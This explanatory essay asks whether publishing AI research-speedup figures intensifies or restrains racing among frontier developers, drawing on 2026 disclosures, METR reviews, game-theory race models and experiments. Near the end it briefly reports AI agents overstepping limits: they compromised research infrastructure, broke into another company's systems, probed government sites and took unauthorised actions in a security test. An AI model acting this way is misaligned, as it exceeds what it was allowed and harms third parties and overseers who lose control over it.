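# Does openness about AI speeding up AI research fuel or dampen racing?

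## What developers disclose about research speedups, and the two claims about racing

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already depend on it. Their models write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs, mostly under human direction. In 2026 two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published detailed figures on how much of the work AI now does. Writers on AI safety and security disagree about how such figures affect the rest of the field. Some expect more racing, which means developing as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival or catch one, sacrificing some safety to do so. Others expect the figures to help with pacing, which means keeping development slow enough for safety work to keep up.

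A research speedup is how much faster a developer's AI research goes because AI does part of it. A company that does in six months what would have taken a year without AI has a speedup of 2. Recursive self-improvement goes much further, with an AI system designing and building its own more capable successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI has not reached this point and will not inevitably reach it. A speedup doesn't require it, since people can still choose every goal while AI does the rest faster. But a better model raises the speedup, and a higher speedup brings the next model sooner, so a developer's speedup is also a rough sign of how close this loop is to running without people.

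### Why released products do not reveal a speedup

Measuring a speedup means comparing a company's actual pace with the pace it would have managed without AI, which nobody observes. Outsiders don't see the actual pace very well either, because they see a model only when it is released, and by then its developer may already be using a stronger internal model to build the next one. Faster releases could also come from more computing power or a new training method, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from automated research.

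This has already happened once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April 2024, the best score began rising about 90% faster. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. AI coders can hardly have caused the change, at least at Anthropic, where Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code before February 2025.

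A developer's own estimate of a speedup can vary widely depending on where it assumes the trend bends. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Anthropic model Mythos Preview, reviews the company's estimates of how much the growth in its models' capability scores had sped up by April 2026. If the trend bends at the model Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends at the next model, Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure depends heavily on one unusually strong model.

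*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure automated AI research or forecast where it is going. It also concludes that a runaway acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies" for what they know. Anthropic agrees that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI speeds up AI development and gives this as its reason for publishing internal data.

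### The 2026 figures

The June figures were mostly about code. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which is slightly different because output per engineer held steady through 2024 and then started to rise. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI.

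Anthropic also tested research judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the human's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude has better judgment than the staff.

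None of these numbers measures a research speedup, and the eightfold rise in code is the easiest to mistake for one. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the same objection in October 2025: even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

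Amdahl's law also limits how much faster coding can speed up research. If coding takes up a share *p* of research time and AI makes it *s* times faster, research becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding becomes eight times faster, research becomes about 1.8 times faster when coding is half the work and about 1.3 times faster when it is a quarter. These shares are illustrative, but Anthropic reports encountering the effect when code became quick to produce and human review of it became a bottleneck.

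Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, finds the code figure more informative than its critics do. Kwa put the eightfold rise through several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which the critics doubt. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

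Staff estimates also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that people calibrate their answers to such surveys poorly. Even if each researcher does get four times as much done, the company does not progress four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observes, or around fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold. If Redwood's guess is right, a true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was already close to doubling its pace,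 whereas Anthropic's estimate implies that such a gain would help only modestly.

Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached a goal set the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (models that act on their own over many steps) for every day of human work. Before June, the agents'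 total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI also reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced, and that it did not expect overall progress to keep up with the growth in agent work. It gave no figure for the speedup itself.

Eleven days later Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic measured the first of these on a scale from Epoch AI. At the level "AI leads", AI does most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. Yang's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, written for a Chinese financial news site, reported that about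 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached that level in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least the level below, "AI collaborates", and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at the company at the same time. The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much faster research went. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little speed if the people checking the results could not keep up.

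The closest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing and computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. That share would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.8. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the trend includes other companies' models. It is also based on tasks with clear answers, on which AI improves most visibly.

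### What a disclosure can show, and who sees it

"Openness" covers several decisions, because a developer can reveal the size of its speedup, the method behind it, how capable its models are, or whether it is slowing down. A rival that knows the size can judge how worried to be. If it learns the method, such as how the agents divide up the work or what training made them good at it, it can go faster too.

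Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Developers can disclose capability data on its own. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and a lower number means a better model. In December Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's curve, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a response in kind. In this case one disclosure prompted another, and both men offered the data as a possible basis for limits on development.

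Whether a developer is slowing down is the hardest of the four to judge, as OpenAI's September data shows. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it put further restrictions on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rival who saw only the Astra figure would conclude that OpenAI had slowed down sharply, when it had mostly shifted computing power to other models.

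Who receives the information also matters. The main audiences are the public (including investors and the press), rival developers, the developer's own government, and foreign governments. Anything on a company website reaches all of them at once, whichever readers the company had in mind. Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's June figures as news about a company worth almost $1 trillion that was preparing to sell shares. Yang's article brought the September figures to Chinese investors and presumably to Chinese developers.

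A developer can also tell one audience more than another. The public version of the August risk report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. "Less than two" and "about two" are nearly the same number, but they could give readers quite different impressions of how urgent the situation is.

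### The two claims

The claim that openness fuels racing runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer announces that AI is making its research much faster.
2. Rivals conclude that its lead will grow, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. A rival six months behind can no longer count on staying only six months behind.
3. Waiting now looks more expensive. Rivals move staff and computing power into automated AI research and spend less time on testing. Investors fund companies that promise the same results, and governments start to treat the matter as one of national power.
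4. The first developer sees the others speeding up and trims its own safety work to keep its place.

If the announcement also reveals the method, rivals get faster directly, even if nobody's motives have changed. The chain also works without the method, because a number alone can be an attention hazard, a risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one already known. Everyone in the field knew that AI might speed up AI research, but a leading company's figure shows that it does, and roughly by how much. Step 3 is the weak point, because a rival already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response.

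The claim that openness dampens racing starts from the same announcement:

1. A developer announces that AI is making its research much faster, and keeps the figures up to date.
2. The public and the government learn how close recursive self-improvement may be while there is still time to act, and press for safeguards.
3. Rivals who publish too can compare positions, and no longer have to assume the worst about each other.
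4. Each can then offer a conditional slowdown, one that it accepts only if the others slow down as well, because it would notice if they did not.
5. Developers can spend more time on safety without handing over the lead.

A single figure may be enough to frighten a rival, but a slowdown requires regular figures that others can check. Verification means checking with evidence that a party does what it says, and a blog post does not provide it. The detection lag, the time it takes others to learn that a rival has changed course, must also be short compared with the lead the rival could gain in that time. A higher speedup makes this harder because the rival can do more research in each month of delay.

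Both claims have defenders. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (March 2023) treated "acceleration risk" as a hazard of the launch, and forecasters recruited by the company predicted that a later, quieter release would reduce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American companies were failing to protect their methods from China, and that Beijing would make an enormous effort once it understood what was at stake. On the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, and the policy writer Dean Ball called in *Time* in 2024 for developers to tell the public when their models reach major new capabilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for some visibility on security grounds, proposing a form of deterrence that depends on states being able to watch each other's AI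 projects. CSET favours carefully designed transparency, and OpenAI wants to encourage a norm of public disclosure. In July 2026, 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked for help in pacing automated AI development, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Anthropic has acted on both claims. In September, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), it urged companies to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Less than two months later, it was redacting METR's evidence to avoid speeding up its competitors.

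## How learning a rival's position changes risk-taking

Both claims depend on what a developer does when it learns a rival's position. It might cut corners on safety because the rival is close, or take more care because the rival is far behind. A developer that doesn't know its rival's position might also cut corners, in case it is losing. Game theorists have modelled this choice since 2013, and a few experiments bear on it. The models differ on whether openness makes a race more dangerous, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how reliably the stronger competitor wins.

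### A race in which the stronger team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins.

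The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

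A team gains exactly one point by dropping every precaution. When *μ* is large, that point is small compared with the differences in capability, so teams have less reason to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

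Take two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1.5.

If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/1.5, and each extra win is worth *s*. But the wins it would have had anyway, half of all races, are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s*/1.5 = 1/2, so *s* is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%.

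If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half that capability. Weak teams take the biggest risks because caution would leave them with little chance of winning. The average risk rises to 50%.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader only has to match the best score its rival could reach with no precautions. It can therefore set its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The average risk is 52%.

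Publishing the teams' capabilities can change the risk in an individual race much more than it changes the average. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. With private knowledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40%. Once both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, equal to its lead, and the risk rises to 70%. But if the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2, publication reduces the risk from 30% to zero, since the leader can be completely safe and still win. With these settings, publication raises the risk whenever the weaker team has more than half the capability of the stronger one, which happens in half of all races.

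The formulas give the following risks of disaster for a few other settings.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but a good part of the increase comes from teams learning about themselves. They argued in 2013 that total ignorance was a fairly realistic case, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Frontier developers now measure their own progress closely, so the effect of publishing is the difference between the last two columns. That difference is 2 percentage points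 in the first row and 15 in the second. In the third row, where the teams dislike each other half as much, publishing makes the race slightly safer. Adding three more teams increases the danger far more than publishing does in any of these settings.

The results in the second row differ so much because the danger has different causes. With private knowledge, a winner is reckless when it knows it is weak, but a weak team can win only if its rivals are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as *μ* grows. With public knowledge, the danger comes from the two best teams being close together, and this becomes rare more slowly.

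The model also assumes that teams choose only once and can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy could hinder the trust an agreement would need. It assumes, too, that everyone knows exactly how much risk each level of safety carries. But as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, even parties trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

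### What changes when the weaker side can win

The assumption that matters most for openness is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it. They kept capability, safety and enmity, reduced the race to two states, and gave the weaker state a chance. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores (capability minus safety, as before), the first state wins with probability

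exp(*m* *k*₁) / (exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when *m* is 1, 86% when it is 6 and 95% when it is 10. When *m* is infinite, the leader always wins, and with full public knowledge the states behave exactly as they do in the 2013 model.

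Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and researchers still have to find an idea that works. They expect it to be high when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because builders then know fairly well what extra effort will gain them.

In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if it shows a wide gap between them, since the laggard gains little by cutting corners and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But if they turn out to be nearly level, they compete harder, because giving up a little safety could decide the race.

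When two fully hostile states know they are exactly level, the equilibrium safety level is 2/*m*, or complete safety if *m* is below 2. The risk of disaster is therefore zero at *m* = 2, 50% at *m* = 4 and 80% at *m* = 10. If one state has a full point more capability than the other, the risk at *m* = 10 drops to about 18%, because the leader raises its safety to about 0.9.

Which effect is larger on average depends mainly on decisiveness. In the paper's main example, with high enmity (0.9) and *μ* = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and less dangerous when *m* is below 6. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

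The effect flips because luck changes the two situations differently. When level rivals can see each other, each cuts corners to gain a small edge. As luck plays a larger role, that edge helps less, and both quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival knows it is probably behind, so it takes risks to try to catch up, and it gives this up more slowly as luck increases. Luck also lets it win sometimes, and the winner is then the state that took the fewest precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the Cold War missile gap this way, as a race that better information might have prevented.

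The two papers mostly agree. Luck plays no part in the 2013 model's race, but even there openness can help if enmity is low. Together, the results suggest that revealing positions is most dangerous when rivals are close, hostile and sure that a small lead will decide the race. It is most likely to help when rivals are far apart, when they could accept the other side winning, or when much still depends on luck.

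It's hard to say how decisive the frontier AI race is. Developers mostly improve on a kind of model they already know how to build, which suggests a decisive race. But the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 coincided with a jump in the rate of progress, and a race where surprises of that size still happen is less decisive than it looks. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI labs regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's predictions. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path of development. The observation is suggestive, but companies also have reasons to invest in safety that neither model includes, such as satisfying customers and regulators.

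In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but one extension lets the loser cause one too. Each state then captures less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care, however much the states know. The extension seems closer to AI, where several developers run powerful internal models at once.

### Certainty about superintelligence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a choice that governments might face. It examines when two states would each find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit such systems until scientists broadly agree that they can be built safely.

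In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The loss from a catastrophe is *C*, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let a catastrophe be much worse than losing to a rival. They also include a measure of technological uncertainty, *σ*, and conclude that certainty that superintelligence can be built encourages racing.

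The size of the effect is clearest when two states are level and think the winner takes everything. If the uncertainty *σ* is 0.1, a state whose rival has paused will pause too only if it puts *C* at about 1.6 or more. If *σ* is 0.2, that threshold falls to about 0.8. When the rival is racing, the thresholds are much higher, at about 8.9 for a *σ* of 0.1 and 2.2 for a *σ* of 0.2.

Between the two thresholds, each state prefers to do whatever the other does. At *σ* = 0.1, this holds for *C* from 1.6 to 8.9. Two governments that both fear catastrophe could end up racing just because neither trusts the other to pause. Models of joint stopping, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), address a related problem.

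In this model, *σ* sets how much luck decides who wins, which is not quite what its name suggests. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so the two values above correspond to an *m* of 10 and 5, on either side of the point where the ranking flipped in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example. The model therefore supports the conclusion that states race harder when they are sure a lead will bring victory. They may plausibly also race harder once they are sure superintelligence is possible, but the model doesn't test this, because one of the two states always succeeds in building it.

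A published research speedup may persuade a government that superintelligence is coming and that the leader will get there first, which favours racing. It may also persuade the same government that people are close to losing control of the process, which raises *C* and favours a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But their model treats *C* as fixed, so it can't show which effect of an announcement would be larger.

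They also assume that each state knows the gap between them. They conjecture, citing the 2013 model, that hiding the gap would make a pause easier to sustain. Given what Emery-Xu and colleagues found, the conjecture probably holds only when the race is decisive.

### What people do when they can see a rival

The models assume that players calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a race. They recruited 471 participants online, paired them at random, and analysed the choices of 338.

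Each participant ran a company in a race against one competitor. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 points more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. After each round, participants could see both players' choices, earnings, risk and progress.

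Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60% (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations), and participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, didn't predict their choices. After the first round, the 60% and 90% groups each chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than either of the other groups.

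In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the competitor's previous move. If the competitor had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression.

The result in the title is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step a participant had fallen behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the participant's first move (*p* = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

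The experiment's rules may also have produced some of this effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra points at no risk. A company losing a race to build powerful AI still faces risk, because it could cause an accident itself and would suffer from anyone else's.

More importantly for the question of openness, the experiment can't show whether hiding the competitor's position would have made participants more careful, because all of them could see it. The results do suggest that people match a rival's behavior more reliably than they respond to its position. If companies behave similarly, evidence that a competitor is cutting its safety testing could do more damage than evidence that it is ahead, and evidence that it is being careful could help.

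These findings apply only partly to AI companies. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds over about ten rounds, with no shared catastrophe, investors or regulators. A company's decision also passes through managers, staff and a board, some of whom might object. Games like this can show that competition alone is enough to produce a response, but not how strong that response would be inside a company. Replacing the people with AI models doesn't solve the problem. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models and found that the response to being ahead or behind differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race.

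The best evidence that directly compares visible and hidden positions comes from prediction contests, where teams compete to build the most accurate forecasts from a set of data. In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2020, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021), Lemus and Marshall studied 57 large contests on the website Kaggle. All of them showed a live public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall modelled competitors' behaviour to estimate what would have happened without one. They estimated that the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. With it, strong competitors stayed in longer and weak ones gave up earlier.

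They also ran a randomised trial with 220 students in 44 small contests, each with five invited players and $50 gift cards for the most accurate predictions. Half of the contests had a leaderboard. These averaged about 39 submissions, compared with about 8 for the others, and their best scores were higher.

The split between strong and weak competitors fits the models' prediction that nearby rivals try harder and distant ones drop out. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, a study of 755 software contests, found a similar split: most contestants did worse when they faced additional competitors, while the most skilled did better. Lemus and Marshall estimated, though, that a leaderboard would lower the best score in about a fifth of the Kaggle contests.

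These prediction contests show that seeing the leaderboard can make strong competitors work harder, which supports part of the claim that openness fuels racing. The claim also requires the extra effort to come at the expense of safety. The contests can't test that, because none of them involved a danger that extra effort could make worse.

### A speedup is a growth rate

In the 2013 and 2023 models, a competitor learns the other side's position, meaning how capable it is now, whereas a research speedup is a growth rate. If two companies are level today and one does research twice as fast as the other, after a year it will be ahead by a year of work at its rival's pace, even if the speedup never rises. The rival therefore has reason to worry before there is any gap.

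How much a published speedup worries a rival depends on the rival's own speedup, which the rival knows and the publisher probably doesn't. A rival whose research has sped up more than the published figure can relax, while one with a smaller speedup learns that it will fall behind. If the two figures match, the companies learn that they will stay close, which is the most dangerous thing they could learn in a decisive race.

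Models in which each side chooses only once can't show whether a company that is level now but expects to fall behind will act like a close competitor or a distant one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closer to an answer because it models a leader and a laggard over time and lets either wait until the technology is safer. In its model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one cuts corners while still behind. That result suggests that the company most likely to take risks after a speedup announcement is one that could still win but doubts it can keep up for long.

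A speedup figure may also change how decisive the race appears. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect fast research progress probably also believe that a small lead will settle the race. In their model, states usually take more risks when they believe the race has become more decisive, even if they learn nothing new about each other's capabilities. In 2023, when the experts they cited thought human-level AI was decades away, they warned that unfounded excitement about language models could needlessly increase the danger. Developers now publish measurements, which are harder to dismiss as hype.

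The published numbers are also vague enough to support very different reactions. For example, METR's range for Anthropic was 1.1 to 2.9 times the company's earlier pace. A rival that started level and kept working at that earlier pace would be about five weeks behind after a year at the low end of the range, and almost two years behind at the high end. A rival that can't tell which is right is in much the same position as the weak state that can't see its opponent, and may take risks in case the higher number is true.

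## Whether frontier developers already race at full effort

A company can respond to a rival's speedup by trying harder only if it was holding back before. Some people who favour openness doubt that any frontier developer is holding back, and conclude that publishing a speedup does little harm.

The objection assumes that a company's resources limit its effort. Suppose a company wants to put effort *w* into development, and its staff, chips and money allow at most *L*. Its actual effort is the smaller of the two. News that a rival has sped up raises *w*, but if *w* was already above *L*, the company's actual effort doesn't change.

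For the same reason, a company that learns its rival is further behind than it feared may not slow down. It will want to do less, but it slows down only if *w* falls below *L*. Anyone who defends openness this way therefore gives up the argument that openness dampens racing by letting rivals reassure each other. Openness could still dampen racing through pressure from the public or the government.

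The objection also takes *L* as fixed, so it doesn't cover published methods, which rivals can copy to raise their own limits.

People more often assume than argue that frontier developers already race at full effort. At least one advocate of openness adopted this view after first expecting announcements of AI milestones to make rivals race harder, but offered no figures. Insiders have come close to saying the same. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, describes every company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but a company under that pressure may still have room to speed up. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed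 for much longer". His remark suggests that labs were scaling about as fast as they could, though it leaves open whether they could have gone faster by doing less safety work.

Other writers imply that developers could still race harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further, saying that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence, induces others to do the same. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues that competition makes developers go faster and more recklessly than they would prefer. These are mostly assertions too, and a leader could accelerate the field just by giving others something to copy, even if they were already working at full effort.

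A company can be at its limit on chips but far from its limit on safety testing, so it helps to look at each resource separately.

### Chips, money and political support

The full-effort view looks strongest for computing power. Chips and data centres take a long time to build, so a company that reads about a rival's speedup can't add much capacity in the next few weeks. Its existing chips are probably already busy. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, its other models within a week took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, as one would expect if other projects had been waiting for chips.

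It's less clear whether developers are already raising as much money as they can. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls AI data centre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to AI. There can't be as much untapped money as there was in 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars, so they evidently expected to raise more.

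How much investors will spend on AI also depends on what they believe about automated AI research. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has said that recursive self-improvement is becoming the central reason for spending on AI infrastructure, according to Lü's 2026 article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. Sekhon added that AI revenue doesn't yet support the spending, but that it would be unwise not to make the bet. Investors and lenders have to cover the difference, and a published figure for how much AI speeds up research could change how much they will provide.

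Political support in Washington is already strong, at least in what officials say. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because China wouldn't. According to Axios, he added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Officials could hardly voice stronger support, but the government can still do more to help AI companies or to restrain them. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this disclosure prompted the Trump administration to take more control of the industry by acting as its gatekeeper.

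### The pauses and delays of 2026

A company determined to go as fast as possible would not pause unless it had to. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026, each more than once if Anthropic's delay in November counts as a pause.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of a wider slowdown. On 18 August, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed scaling. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

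OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

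Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

These pauses are fairly weak evidence that the companies were racing at less than full effort. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and a developer in that position has legal and commercial reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals are doing. It may also be unable to trust its training runs until it has fixed the problem.

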